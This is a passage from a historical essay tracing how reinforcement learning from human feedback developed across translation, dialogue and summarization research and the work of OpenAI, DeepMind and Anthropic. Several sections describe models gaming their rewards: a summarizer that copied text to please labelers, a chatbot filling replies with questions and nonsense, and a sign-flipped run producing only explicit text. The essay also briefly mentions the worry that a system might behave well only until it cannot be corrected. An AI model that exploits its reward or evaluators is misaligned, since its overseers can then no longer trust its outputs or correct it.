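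The two groups thus combined the same new algorithm with human feedback at almost the same time, which fits Merton's view that discoveries follow from the available tools. Nguyen and colleagues gave cost as their motive. A bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than write one, and Facebook was already asking users to rate translations with one to five stars. In their abstract, they call translation a natural problem for "reinforcement learning from human feedback".

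### Ratings from real people

Kreutzer and Riezler first used feedback from real users in a project with two other researchers to improve the translation of product titles on an e-commerce site. They used 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale, which users had given to about 70,000 titles. The system did not learn from the ratings, although the same methods worked with simulated scores. The group suspected that the ratings were too unreliable.

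Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) studied how reliably people judge translations in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They used 400 pairs of German-to-English translations of TED talks. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations separately on a five-point scale, while 14 others chose the better translation in each pair. Some items appeared twice so the researchers could check whether people agreed with themselves as well as with each other.

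They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The students' agreement was similarly low on both tasks, at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Some people rate more strictly than others, and rescaling each person's ratings to the same average and spread raised agreement to 0.28. No such correction exists for comparisons. People were more consistent with themselves when comparing than when rating (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few raters this difference could be due to chance.

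Next, Kreutzer and colleagues trained two reward estimators, which are what RLHF researchers call reward models. One learned to predict the average rating of a translation. The other learned from the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model. They then used reinforcement learning to train the translation system on the estimated rewards, with these results:

| Source of the reward | BLEU |
|---|---|
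| None (starting system) | 27.0 |
| The human ratings, used directly | 27.5 |
| Estimator trained on human comparisons | 27.8 |
| Estimator trained on human ratings | 28.1 |
| Estimator trained on simulated ratings | 28.2 |
| Unlimited simulated ratings | 32.5 |

This is recognisably RLHF for text, more than a year before OpenAI's 2019 paper. Kreutzer and colleagues did not use a KL penalty, but they knew about the danger it addresses. They kept the system's random sampling close to its most probable translations to avoid producing text unlike any the estimator had seen.

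The gain of 1.1 points is small compared with the roughly 7 points that reference translations would have given, and it may not be entirely due to the students' ratings. To keep the estimators from memorising such a small dataset, Kreutzer and colleagues added 90,000 translations with automatic scores and drew 80% of the training batches from them. The estimator trained on human ratings did almost exactly as well as the one trained on simulated ratings. This may be because the students' ratings were nearly as good as automatic ones, or because much of both estimators' performance came from the 90,000 examples they shared.

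Kreutzer and colleagues cite the 2017 paper in three places. They say their work differs from it because their system learns from stored feedback instead of interacting with people. They list it with Knox and Stone's work as an example of learning a reward function from people. They also follow it in using the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons, but their work depended little on the paper for this, since the formula dates from 1952, the group had been learning from comparisons since 2016, and its better result came from ratings rather than comparisons.

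The idea of a separate reward estimator is harder to trace. The group's papers from 2016 and April 2017 did not include one, so the idea may have come from the 2017 paper. But it could also have come from TAMER or from quality estimation, an established task in translation research in which a program predicts how good a translation is without a reference. Kreutzer and colleagues discuss this task as a close relative. They also had an obvious reason to want an estimator, because people could never rate the millions of sentences that a translation system needs. Their paper therefore probably owes something to the 2017 paper, but the group would quite likely have done similar work without it.

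Translation researchers also reached the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's about how to ask people for feedback. Kreutzer and colleagues recommended ratings rather than comparisons, and two years later *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* criticized others for promoting comparisons without evaluating their reliability. This was a little unfair, as Ziegler and colleagues had reported how often their labelers agreed. Still, the preference for ratings suggests that RLHF might have used star ratings if it had developed from translation research.

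### Learning from conversation

Dialogue researchers had used reinforcement learning for years, mostly in systems that look things up or make bookings by choosing from a small set of moves. In 2012, Sugiyama and colleagues estimated the reward such a system needs from preferences between dialogues, which they derived from people's ratings. They used it to control what kind of thing the system said next, but not the wording. Christiano and colleagues cited their paper, which is an early example of learning a reward from preferences in dialogue research.

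*Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), by Jiwei Li and colleagues at Facebook, trained a bot through conversation with a teacher. The teacher gave the bot a short story or a set of facts and asked questions about it. After each answer, the teacher responded with a numerical reward, a comment in ordinary language, or both. Li and colleagues used a simulated teacher for experiments that had to be repeatable, and people on Mechanical Turk for others. Human teachers cannot respond after every small update, so the researchers collected their feedback in batches. According to *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), Li's later account, the work was motivated by the idea that people learn language by communicating, not from labelled datasets.

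The paper appeared in November 2016, so it is independent of the 2017 paper. But it is further from RLHF than the translation papers, because the questions had right answers and the teacher was mostly correcting errors rather than expressing preferences. There was also no reward model to replace the teacher's feedback.

Facebook researchers continued in this direction. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), by Braden Hancock and colleagues, describes a chatbot that keeps learning from its users. It learns both what to say and how to estimate the user's satisfaction. If the estimate is above 0.5, the bot stores the user's reply as a new example to imitate. If it is below, the bot asks what it should have said and stores the answer. The developers periodically retrain the bot on everything collected so far.

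Like a reward model, the satisfaction estimate is a learned prediction of human approval, but the bot uses it only to decide which examples to collect, and all the learning is supervised. The design takes nothing distinctive from the 2017 paper. It continues Facebook's earlier work on textual feedback, and it shows that a group interested in human feedback could pursue research that led away from RLHF. Yi and colleagues, also in 2019, came closer to RLHF. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Yi's group learned rewards from people to improve a dialogue model, but smoothed the rewards so that they could use supervised learning.

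### Where the KL penalty came from

One part of RLHF came from outside the research that produced the 2017 paper. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues tried to improve a network that wrote melodies. It had learned from existing music to predict the next note, much as a language model predicts the next word, but its melodies wandered without a theme. The researchers added rewards for following rules of music theory. These rules were incomplete, so a network rewarded only for following them would lose what it had learned from real music.

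Earlier researchers who combined pretraining with reinforcement learning had mostly used pretraining as a starting point and let the later training overwrite it. Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original network and charged the new one for moving away from it. Their objective was

expected reward / c − KL(policy, starting model)

where c is a constant. Multiplying both terms by c does not change which policy is best, and turns this into the RLHF objective, with c in the place of β. Listeners found the resulting melodies significantly more pleasing than those of the original network. The method also worked for generating molecules, where the rewards measured how suitable a molecule was as a drug and how easy it was to make.

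Jaques worked at Google Brain and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her co-authors included researchers from Cambridge and Montreal. Their paper appeared seven months before the 2017 paper. Its mathematics came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalised for departing from some prior behaviour. Jaques and her colleagues cite work on KL control from 2007 and 2012, to which they added the idea of treating a pretrained sequence model as the prior behaviour.

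Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the penalty to dialogue. They put more than 40 chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies. They looked for signs of enjoyment in what people wrote instead of asking them for judgments. The rewards included positive sentiment, longer conversations and laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha". They also rewarded the bot for asking questions, since that is part of listening well.

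The bots had to learn from this fixed set of conversations without trying out new replies. A network estimated how much future reward each possible next word would bring. Its estimates for words that were rare in the data were mostly noise, and an algorithm that always picks the highest estimate will often pick one that is too high. The KL penalty discourages this, much as it keeps an RLHF policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

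A bot trained without the penalty learned to ask a question in every turn and to fill all 30 tokens it was allowed, mostly with nonsense. Bots trained with it wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite. Ninety Mechanical Turk workers rated the bots on five qualities, using seven-point scales. The bots with the penalty scored about 14 to 15 points out of 35, compared with 11 to 12 for the same kind of bot without it. The trained bots drew more positive reactions than the original pretrained model, but people did not rate their quality any higher. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to rewards that did not cover everything that makes a conversation good.

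Jaques and colleagues cited the 2017 paper only as an example of asking people to press a button, which they wanted to avoid. They thought this approach does not scale, and their data partly supported them. Users could vote replies up or down but seldom did, and a bot trained on the votes scored 13.0 points, against 15.4 for one trained on sentiment. Their paper barely depends on the citation, and its main technique came from Jaques's earlier work.

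In this case, OpenAI's researchers borrowed a standard part of RLHF for language models from people who had been working on music and chat. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they were following both of Jaques's papers in using a KL constraint, and the 2017 paper contains no such penalty. By the same test as before, that does not make Jaques's papers indispensable. Anyone who trains a language model without a penalty will soon notice the problem, and could have found the remedy in the control literature. Reinforcement learning researchers also knew the KL divergence from trust region policy optimization, a 2015 algorithm that uses it to keep each update small.

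### What the systems lacked

By the middle of 2019, translation and dialogue researchers had published most of the parts of RLHF for text. One group had trained a system on a reward learned from real people's judgments, and another had used a KL penalty towards a pretrained model. None of the translation papers cited concerns about advanced AI as a motive. Jaques and colleagues mentioned safety, but they meant testing a chatbot before release so that it would not behave inappropriately.

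Yet the results were modest, probably mainly because the models were limited. Kreutzer and colleagues' translation system had learned from 5.9 million pairs of sentences and could only translate. Feedback could adapt it to a new subject but could not bring out abilities it lacked. Their reward estimators were at a greater disadvantage, since they were small networks that had to learn what a good translation looks like from the students' judgments and the automatic scores. The better one's correlation with an automatic measure of translation quality was only about 0.22 in absolute value. Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, built both the policy and the reward model from GPT-2, which had already learned a great deal about English.

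The chatbots had the same weakness. Jaques and colleagues trained theirs on film dialogue and Reddit conversations. They knew of the newer transformer design, on which GPT-2 is based, but used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, because these suited their plans for later work. Their best bot in the main comparison scored 2.6 out of 7 for quality, and it is hard to learn fine preferences from people talking to a system that barely makes sense.

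Translation researchers also had less need for preference training than developers of general assistants. They could usually buy or find reference translations, which taught a system more per sentence than ratings did. Ratings were a way to save money, especially for languages with little translated text. An assistant that has to handle any request often has no reference answer to learn from. So even a successful translation method might not have spread to other fields until someone had a general language model and needed a way to make it useful.

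Dialogue research gives some idea of how the work might have continued once researchers had such a model. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020) introduced Microsoft's DialogRPT, a set of models based on GPT-2 that predict which of two replies will get more feedback from Reddit users. The researchers trained them on 133 million pairs without having to hire labelers. When they used these models, together with one that estimated whether a reply sounded human, to rank a chatbot's candidate replies, human evaluators preferred the results. The researchers did not change the chatbot itself, but they suggested using the ranking score as a reward for reinforcement learning in future work, which would have completed the RLHF procedure. Ziegler and colleagues had published that step a year earlier, so the suggestion is not evidence that Microsoft's researchers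 would have arrived at it on their own.

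## Summarization research and the two papers of September 2019

In September 2019, two groups posted papers, fifteen days apart, in which they trained summarizers against reward models fitted to human judgments. One group worked mostly at the Technical University of Darmstadt, with colleagues at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, and the other worked at OpenAI. The two papers are the best candidate for a multiple discovery of RLHF for language, since they share a task, a collection of news articles and a basic design.

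### The trouble with ROUGE

Summarization researchers usually grade their systems with ROUGE, which counts how many words or short word sequences from a human-written reference summary also appear in the system's summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Suppose the reference is "the court freed the editor". The summary "the editor freed the court" contains all five words and three of the four pairs, so it scores 100% on ROUGE-1 and 75% on ROUGE-2, although it reverses who freed whom. The summary "a judge released the journalist" is accurate but scores only 20% on ROUGE-1, because it shares one word with the reference.

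These errors matter less when researchers average each system's scores over many articles, and ROUGE works well for comparing systems this way. But by 2018 several groups were using ROUGE as a reward in reinforcement learning, which only helps if the best of several summaries of the same article gets the highest score.

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, tested how well ROUGE matches human judgments of summaries. They used ratings that other researchers had collected for 500 news articles. Each article had four machine-written summaries and one written by a person, and five crowd workers had rated each summary. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and the average rating was only 0.29, where 1 would mean that the two always ranked summaries in the same order. None of the eleven other automatic scores got above 0.33. They also used ROUGE-1 to pick out good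 summaries, defined as those that people rated at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and placed in the top two of the five. About 60% of the summaries picked did not meet that definition.

OpenAI's researchers had much the same complaint. Ziegler and colleagues quote a 2017 summarization paper by Romain Paulus and colleagues, who found that optimising for ROUGE alone can make summaries worse. So both groups had a reason unrelated to advanced AI for wanting a learned reward.

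Summarization researchers had also learned scores from human judgments before. In 2013, Annie Louis and Ani Nenkova used a regression model to predict ratings from features of a summary. Maxime Peyrard and Iryna Gurevych also learned a score from human judgments in 2018, and Gurevych co-wrote *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. But these earlier models were not very good. When Böhm and colleagues tested Peyrard and Gurevych's method on their own data, its correlation with human ratings was below 0.2.

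### APRIL

Three members of the Darmstadt group had already built a summarizer that learns from comparisons. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) called it *APRIL*, for Active Preference Reinforcement Learning. (Akrour and colleagues had given their 2012 method the same name. The summarization paper does not cite theirs, even though Akrour was working at Darmstadt by then.)

APRIL takes about ten news articles on one topic and selects sentences from them to make a 100-word summary. Training such a system normally requires reference summaries, which take a lot of work to produce. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych cite an estimate of 3,000 hours of human work for one fairly simple evaluation. They wanted to ask a user to compare summaries instead.

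They started from the comparison method that Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues had developed for translation. That method needs hundreds of thousands of answers, even from a simulated user who never makes mistakes. They attributed this to two features of the method. It mostly presents pairs of summaries that it estimates to be far apart in quality, which separates good summaries from bad ones quickly but finds the best one slowly. It also uses each answer for only one update.

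APRIL splits the work into two phases. In the first, the user compares 10 or 100 pairs of summaries, and APRIL fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers. Each summary's score is a weighted sum of 200 numbers that represent the word pairs in it. Ten answers are far too few to settle 200 weights, so APRIL mixes the result with an existing formula that rewards coverage and penalises repetition:

score = α × learned score + (1 − α) × formula score

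Gao, Meyer and Gurevych set α to 0.3 after ten comparisons and to 0.7 after 100. After ten comparisons, the learned score alone ranked summaries no better than the formula did. The best strategy for choosing questions was to ask about summaries whose estimated probability of being the best one was closest to 50%.

The second phase needs no input from the user. A reinforcement learning algorithm builds 5,000 summaries sentence by sentence, and the reward for each is the share of other candidates that it outranks. A summary that outranks 9,000 out of 10,000 candidates gets a reward of 0.9. RLHF has the same division of labour. The whole system ran on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory.

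On a standard set of 50 topics, APRIL's summaries reached a ROUGE-1 score of 0.410 after ten comparisons. The translation method reached 0.378 after ten and 0.392 after 100, and the formula without any user reached 0.372. But the user in these tests was a program that computed its preferences from three ROUGE scores. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych justified this by citing evidence that people's preferences correlate strongly with ROUGE, but that is hard to reconcile with what they reported a year later in their paper with Böhm. The experiments show that APRIL can recover a known formula from a few comparisons, but they provide much less evidence about whether it can learn what people want.

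Seven people then read pairs of summaries on three topics, and all seven preferred APRIL's summary every time. But even in this test, the system had learned from the simulated user, and people only judged the results.

The follow-up, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019), made more use of real users. Twelve people compared summaries, taking 43 seconds per pair on average. They took 102 seconds to mark the important word pairs in a single summary, as an earlier system of Meyer's had required. The new version of APRIL used a neural network for the reinforcement learning phase. Gao and colleagues reported that this version beat the translation method after ten rounds, with both real and simulated users.

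### One reward model for every reader

APRIL learned a new score for each user and topic. Böhm and colleagues, who posted their paper on 3 September 2019, trained a single reward model for use on any news article. They trained it on the 2,500 rated summaries they had used to test ROUGE.

The reward model uses BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn the article and the summary each into a list of numbers. A small network then combines the two lists into a score. Böhm and colleagues trained only the small network, because they had too few summaries to fine-tune BERT and limited computing power. Unlike ROUGE, their model needs no reference summary.

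They trained it in two ways. The first minimised the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. The second turned the ratings into comparisons, up to ten for each article's five summaries, and used the same Bradley–Terry loss as RLHF. On summaries the model had not seen in training, its scores had a correlation of 0.505 with the human ratings when it was trained on comparisons and 0.487 when it was trained to predict ratings directly.

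BERT made a much bigger difference than the choice of loss. The same kind of network with older text encoders reached at most 0.354, and the best design without BERT reached 0.396. This suggests that weak models had held back the translation work too. It also means that no one could have done this work before late 2018, when BERT came out.

Böhm and colleagues used the reward model to train two summarizers, one of which builds a summary by copying whole sentences. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 on average, on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.27 for the better of two existing systems. It is hard to say how much of the difference was due to the learned reward, because the researchers also gave the summarizer a bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences, and the opening of a news article is often a good summary. They set the size of the bonus by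 looking at the results.

The second summarizer offers a cleaner test. It selects sentences and passes them to another network, which rewrites them. Its developers had trained the selector with ROUGE as the reward. Böhm and colleagues replaced ROUGE with their reward model, so that the reward for each new sentence was the resulting increase in the predicted score. They did not change the rewriting network, but they added a limit on length. Three people rated summaries of 20 documents, and the average rating rose from 1.75 for the old version to 2.20 for the new one. The new version was rated higher on 15 documents and the old one on three. The ROUGE-1 score fell from 40.9 to 39.2. Twenty documents is a small sample, but a difference in ratings this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.006).

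The rewriting network still garbled facts. One article said that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after Floyd Mayweather was almost two hours late for a workout, but in the summary Mayweather made the promise.

Böhm and colleagues stressed that they needed only 2,500 ratings, while leading systems learn from 287,000 reference summaries. This comparison somewhat understates the data they used, because each rating was an average of five people's and the rewriting network had learned from reference summaries in the usual way. They also suggested using rewards learned from human judgments for translation, text simplification and dialogue.

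### Fine-tuning GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues posted their paper on 18 September. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) rather than building on an existing summarizer.

In their easier tasks, which were about style, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue a passage from a book in a way that was either cheerful or vividly descriptive. Training on 5,000 comparisons was enough for labelers to prefer the fine-tuned model to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons brought no further improvement. The researchers also trained a version against an automatic classifier that had learned to recognise positive product reviews. Here too, the reward learned from human comparisons did better than a convenient substitute, with labelers preferring the model trained on it 77% of the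 time.

Summarizing news articles and Reddit posts was harder, and the main models used 60,000 comparisons for each. During training, labelers judged the policy's latest summaries, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. Labelers preferred the resulting models to those trained with a simpler method that used only summaries from the original GPT-2.

Labelers preferred the model's summaries to those of a supervised model 97% of the time on Reddit and 80% on news, and to the human-written references 96% and 84% of the time. But the model had mostly learned to copy. About 71% of its sentences on Reddit and 98% on news came straight from the source. It did choose what to copy, and usually skipped openings such as "hi" or "okay", but so did the original GPT-2. A program that copied the first three sentences beat it on both datasets.

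OpenAI's post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), explained how this had happened. The researchers had told labelers to penalise false statements, but had not told them to penalise copying. A labeler who wanted to work quickly could pick whichever summary was copied. The researchers themselves thought the human-written summaries were better. When choosing the best of four summaries, labelers agreed with researchers only about 40% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and random guessing would give 25%.

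Copying did at least keep the summaries mostly accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 29 accurate on news and 26 on Reddit, compared with 19 and 8 for the supervised model.

In one training run, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce text that the reward model scored as low as possible. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as very bad, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the passage it was continuing. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested that labelers should be able to stop a run, just as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop the line.

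Ziegler and colleagues did the work partly because they expected learned rewards to improve language systems, especially in dialogue, where it is hard to define the goal without asking the person in the conversation. They also wanted to prepare for methods of supervising advanced AI in which people and models would have to discuss complicated questions. One such method was debate, where models argue with each other in front of a human judge. In its post, OpenAI puts safety first and describes the aim as moving safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". Böhm and colleagues wanted to produce better summaries and did not give safety as a reason.

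### How alike the two methods are

| Part | Böhm and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | News summaries | News and Reddit summaries, two styles of story continuation |
| Human judgments | Existing ratings of 2,500 summaries | New choices of the best of four outputs, 5,000 per style task and 60,000 per summarization task |
| Reward model | Small network on top of frozen BERT | GPT-2 with a new final layer |
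| Loss | Bradley–Terry, on pairs made from ratings | The same formula, extended to four options |
| Policy | Two purpose-built sentence selectors | GPT-2 |
| Limit on drift | None | KL penalty |
| New judgments during training | No | Yes, for the main summarization models |
| Final test | 20 or 30 articles, with three or five raters | 1,024 articles per comparison, with three labelers each |

The middle steps of the two procedures are nearly identical. Both groups used a pretrained language model to read the text, fitted a score with the same formula, and made that score the reward for a reinforcement learning algorithm. Both also found that human judgments disagreed with ROUGE. Labelers preferred OpenAI's main news model to the supervised model, which had a higher ROUGE score.

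The policies differed greatly in what they could produce, though. Böhm and colleagues' policies could only choose sentences from the article, so they could not drift into strings of happy-sounding words, which is probably why they worked without a KL penalty. GPT-2 could write anything, which made the penalty necessary and also made the method useful for more than summaries. The accident with the reversed sign could not have happened at Darmstadt, where the worst possible output was a bad summary of a news article.

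OpenAI's experiments were far larger, but the Darmstadt test was better in one respect, because Böhm and colleagues trained on crowd workers' ratings and then had other people judge the results. Ziegler and colleagues used the same pool of labelers for training and evaluation. They admitted the risk that a model could learn the labelers' habits and be rated highly for matching them, which is more or less what happened.

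### Did Darmstadt need the 2017 paper?

Neither group can have got the idea from the other's September paper. Böhm and colleagues' paper, from Darmstadt, came out fifteen days before Ziegler and colleagues'. Ziegler and colleagues had seen it, since they call it concurrent work, but they could hardly have collected and used all those comparisons in that time. Most of the Darmstadt work was probably done before the summer, because the paper gives Gao's affiliation as Darmstadt but notes that he had been at Royal Holloway in London since June.

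It is harder to tell whether Böhm and colleagues needed the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They don't cite it, but their group certainly knew about it. APRIL cited it in 2018, and all three people who wrote APRIL also worked on the September paper. In June 2019, Gao and colleagues discussed the 2017 paper in several sentences, along with its 2018 follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues. The September paper therefore cannot be a multiple discovery in the strict sense.

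In 2018, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych mentioned the 2017 paper only once, as an example of preference-based reinforcement learning applied to Atari games. For the field as a whole, they cited the survey by Wirth and colleagues. They chose one of the algorithms they tested because Wirth had used it for robots, and they thanked Wirth and Fürnkranz for comments. Both had worked at Darmstadt, so the group could learn about preference-based reinforcement learning from colleagues at its own university.

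In 2019, Gao and colleagues treated the 2017 method mainly as something to improve on. They complained that it failed on some robotics tasks even after 5,000 rounds of interaction. This is slightly wrong, since the tasks that took more than 5,000 comparisons were Atari games. Gao and colleagues wanted a system that could learn from ten rounds. Their neural version of APRIL borrowed its main techniques from DQN, a 2015 system that learned Atari games from the score, without human feedback.

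Most of the other parts have sources outside the 2017 paper as well:

- For the Bradley–Terry formula, the Darmstadt group cited the original 1952 paper.
- Seonggi Ryang and Takeshi Abekawa had used reinforcement learning to build summaries in 2012.
- Arun Chaganty and colleagues had collected the human ratings for a 2018 study of automatic metrics.
- Kreutzer and colleagues had already used a learned reward for translation, and Böhm and colleagues cite them for the idea that comparisons are cheap to collect.

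The Darmstadt paper would probably have appeared at about the same time, and in much the same form, without the 2017 paper. The best argument for dependence is the group's move from APRIL, with its separate score for every user, to a general reward model, which was closer to what Christiano and colleagues had done. Gao, Meyer and two colleagues took an intermediate step in July 2019 with *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation*. They learned a reward from ROUGE scores and cited the paper by Ibarz and colleagues, so the work from OpenAI and DeepMind may have encouraged them to think in terms of a reusable reward. But Böhm and colleagues describe their own advance as learning from human ratings, where the July paper had used ROUGE. The group had just shown how badly ROUGE tracks human ratings and had a public dataset of those ratings, so it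 did not need the Atari research to take that step.

The OpenAI paper would not have, since it came from some of the same people and extended their earlier work.

### What OpenAI credited, and what was reached twice

OpenAI's researchers were fairly generous to the Darmstadt group. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that Böhm and colleagues had examined the learned reward and policy on news articles in more detail, while their own interest was in more tasks and larger scale. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their method followed both papers, which they described as fine-tuning language models from human feedback. That description doesn't quite fit the work of Böhm and colleagues, who did not fine-tune BERT and whose summarizers were not pretrained language models.

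The same researchers also called the 2019 OpenAI paper the most similar to their work, and the changes they listed were mostly responses to problems that Ziegler and colleagues had run into. So they credited Darmstadt with having the same idea, and there is little sign that OpenAI's later method would have been different without the Darmstadt work.

People who argue over who invented RLHF may have any of four achievements in mind. Only the third, the application to language models, is a serious candidate for a second discovery here, and it qualifies under the functional standard. One line of research led from robots and Atari games to GPT-2, and a second, academic line led from translation and document summarization to a reward model built on BERT. Both produced a text system that learned from a reward fitted to human judgments, and the academic line would probably have done so without the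 other. It was slightly ahead by that standard, since Kreutzer and colleagues had trained a translation system this way in 2018, though without a pretrained language model.

Under the strict standard, only OpenAI did preference-based fine-tuning. Nobody at Darmstadt had fine-tuned a general language model on human judgments, and Böhm and colleagues did not list it as future work. In principle, they could have tried it. Ziegler and colleagues' main experiments used hundreds of thousands of answers from paid labelers, including those used only for evaluation, but the style tasks needed only 5,000, which a university could have afforded. The Darmstadt group would also have needed a reason to try. A summarization group judges its work by the quality of its summaries, and on news articles OpenAI's larger and more general system still did worse than copying the first three sentences.

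## How the work passed between OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic

By the end of 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all published work on language systems trained with RLHF. Many of the same people worked on these systems, and several of them changed employers along the way. This makes the case for a multiple discovery weaker than it would be if each company had arrived at the method separately.

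The overlap begins with "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), a joint paper by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. Tom Brown listed Google Brain as his affiliation but did his part of the work at OpenAI. Because DeepMind was a co-discoverer in 2017, it cannot also count as a second discoverer later. Anthropic was not founded until 2021.

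### From Atari to language models at OpenAI

In 2023, Christiano published an account of how the work developed. He was answering critics who thought it had done harm by making AI systems more profitable, so he had some reason to play down its commercial importance, but less reason to get the order of events wrong. Other evidence supports much of his chronology.

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, two years before he joined OpenAI full-time. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want was to have people rate its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He also expected problems, because the consequences of an action are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until nobody could correct it. He wanted to work on those problems, but most of the machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive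 human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong afterwards. RLHF was a way to show them that such training worked. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he called RLHF "the most basic thing you can do" and said he did not think it was the best approach.

If Christiano remembers those conversations correctly, they are evidence that deep learning researchers were not about to do this themselves. They are weaker evidence about the academics who had been working on learning from preferences since 2011, and who plainly didn't think it was hopeless.

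He considered starting with feedback from a program, to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of answers. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that using human feedback from the start would be more compelling. This was good advice, because Akrour and colleagues had already published several papers that used a program in place of a human expert, and another might have seemed to add little.

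Christiano then planned to move to language models by the middle of 2018. He hoped to have a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. In amplification, a person judges a model's answer to a hard question with help from the model's answers to easier ones. He later judged both estimates too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. In mid-2017, his colleague Alec Radford helped him build a prototype with an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up.

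Christiano had the idea, the experience and the right employer, but he still could not make his prototype work well on text in 2017. The translation researchers ran into much the same limit. Judging by these results, better pretrained models probably did more than anything else to determine when RLHF for language became possible.

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time. According to Christiano, Irving was more convinced than Christiano was that language was the right place to work, and wanted to begin with RLHF and then use debate to go beyond it. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models, and its first RLHF project became the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because OpenAI was still developing GPT-2.

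Irving gave Filan (2022) a similar account in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. He said that he, Christiano and Amodei had been thinking about safety methods on paper and with toy mathematical models. Because the methods involved people and machines talking through problems, they eventually had to try them on language.

Irving's slides from April 2019, *Safety at OpenAI*, are better evidence than either man's memory. Irving (2019) listed four safety teams, including Reflection, which he led according to the podcast Clearer Thinking (2024). Reflection planned to use RLHF by asking people many questions about what is good, training a reward predictor to mimic their answers, and training agents against the predictor. Ziegler and colleagues published their paper five months later. Irving also warned that direct human feedback might break down once AI exceeded human ability, and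 named amplification, debate and a DeepMind proposal called recursive reward modelling as possible remedies. So OpenAI's safety researchers were keeping track of DeepMind's plans, and the two groups were not working in isolation.

### Did OpenAI build bigger models for this?

Amodei has made a stronger claim, which would make it harder to date RLHF by when its components appeared. In a conversation among its founders that Anthropic published, he said that using RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the earlier models had not been smart enough for it. If so, Amodei and his co-authors on the 2017 paper helped to improve language models partly so that they could use the method.

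The claim that interest in RLHF was "the whole reason" OpenAI scaled up its language models is surely too strong. Amodei did say something like it in 2019, when he told a journalist that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. But another founder immediately added that the safety team also wanted to forecast AI progress so that people would take safety seriously. Radford also had his own research on language models, which had produced GPT-1. Without the interest in RLHF, OpenAI might have scaled up its models somewhat later, but it is hard to believe it would never have done so.

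### Into production, and two other projects

After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. In 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues improved the summarization results until, in Christiano's view, the method seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe, who had worked on the summarization paper, eventually led this effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike, by then at OpenAI, took over the original team. (Stanford CS25's *Language and Human Alignment* introduces Leike as the head of OpenAI's alignment team and a former DeepMind researcher.)

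Leike, a DeepMind author of the 2017 paper, was now running a team at OpenAI, while Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on language, was running one at DeepMind.

The original team also worked on the harder problem that had interested Christiano from the beginning. In September 2021, Jeff Wu, Christiano, Leike and colleagues published a method for summarizing whole books. Reading a whole book to compare two summaries of it would take a labeler too long, so their model summarized short sections, then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. A labeler could judge each step by reading only the text that went into it. The method resembled a simple form of amplification, because people relied on the model's earlier summaries to judge its later ones. The results were sensible but uneven, and only about 5% of the book summaries matched human-written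 ones in quality.

None of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper worked on WebGPT, which appeared in December 2021. Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. The model first learned to imitate people doing the same task in a text-based browser. The researchers then trained a reward model on comparisons of answers. Their best system generated many answers and picked the one the reward model scored highest, without using reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

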